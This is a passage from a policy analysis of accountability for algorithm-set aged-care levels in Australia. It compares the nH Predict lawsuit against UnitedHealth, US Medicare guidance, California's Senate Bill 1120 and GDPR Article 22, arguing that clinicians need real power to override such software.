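An assessor currently answers for the inputs but has no control over the output. If a family complains that level 4 is too low, the easiest explanation is that the assessor recorded something badly, and sometimes that will be true. But if the answers were right and the rule was wrong, the assessor still has to explain a result she may disagree with. She is then in the moral crumple zone that Elish described, where the nearest person takes the blame for a system that others designed.

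The ban on overrides also gives assessors a reason to distort the record. An assessor who believes that the woman needs level 7 could lower her functional score by one point, and nobody reading the form would notice. The record would be false even if the motive was kind, and a registered nurse who wrote it could have to answer to her professional board. The false answers would also enter the data that the department uses to adjust the algorithm. An open override is safer because everyone can see that the assessor disagreed and why.

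The delegate who signs the decision can be accountable for checking that the assessment is complete and free of obvious errors, but not for a level she had no power to change. The officials who designed the algorithm and the minister responsible for the Rules are accountable for that level. They should have to publish how often the tool's results differ from clinicians' judgements and explain what they did about the differences.

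The care provider still owes the woman a duty of care, even if her budget doesn't cover the visits its nurse thinks she needs.

### nH Predict and California's law

A dispute in the United States shows that formal power to overrule software may not be enough. The software in dispute, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long that patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. It comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group owns. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public health insurance for older Americans.

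In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They alleged that the company had used nH Predict to end payment for nursing-home care that doctors considered necessary, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Like the Australian review figures, that percentage covers only contested decisions, and very few patients appeal. UnitedHealth denied that the tool makes coverage decisions, saying that it helps staff plan a patient's care and that doctors decide coverage using Medicare's criteria.

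In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them, but allowed those for breach of contract and good faith to continue. The ruling did not decide whether the software had replaced doctors' judgement.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health news outlet STAT in 2023 that naviHealth had set staff a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. Employees with a target that tight will rarely disagree with the software, even if they are allowed to. If Australia restores the override and then judges assessment organisations by how seldom they use it, assessors could face similar pressure.

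US regulators have responded by requiring insurers to decide each patient's case individually. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use software to predict the length of a stay, but could not end care based on that prediction alone. They must first assess the patient's condition.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, Senate Bill 1120, took effect on January 1, 2025. Under it, only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer couldn't avoid it by arguing that a rules-based system isn't AI.

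The Act may do little for patients like those in the Minnesota case, because it applies to health plans and insurers that California regulates, and federal law largely governs Medicare Advantage. It also doesn't ensure that the clinician examines the case properly. A doctor who approves hundreds of software-drafted denials a day might comply with the wording without giving each case the review the Act intends.

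A law like California's would not fit the Australian system exactly, because an insurer decides whether a particular treatment is medically necessary, while Australia divides a limited budget among people who nearly all need some help. But California's legislators and Australia's Ombudsman agree that someone with clinical knowledge should be able to stop software from giving a patient less than they need.

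### Article 22 of the GDPR

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Decisions that use health data need explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, along with safeguards. European data protection authorities say that a human signature doesn't take a decision outside the article unless the person signing has the authority and competence to change it. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By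 that reasoning, Article 22 would probably apply to a European version of the Integrated Assessment Tool, even though an assessor enters the answers and a delegate signs the decision. A national parliament could still authorise such a tool if it provided safeguards, such as a way for the older person to have someone reconsider the result.
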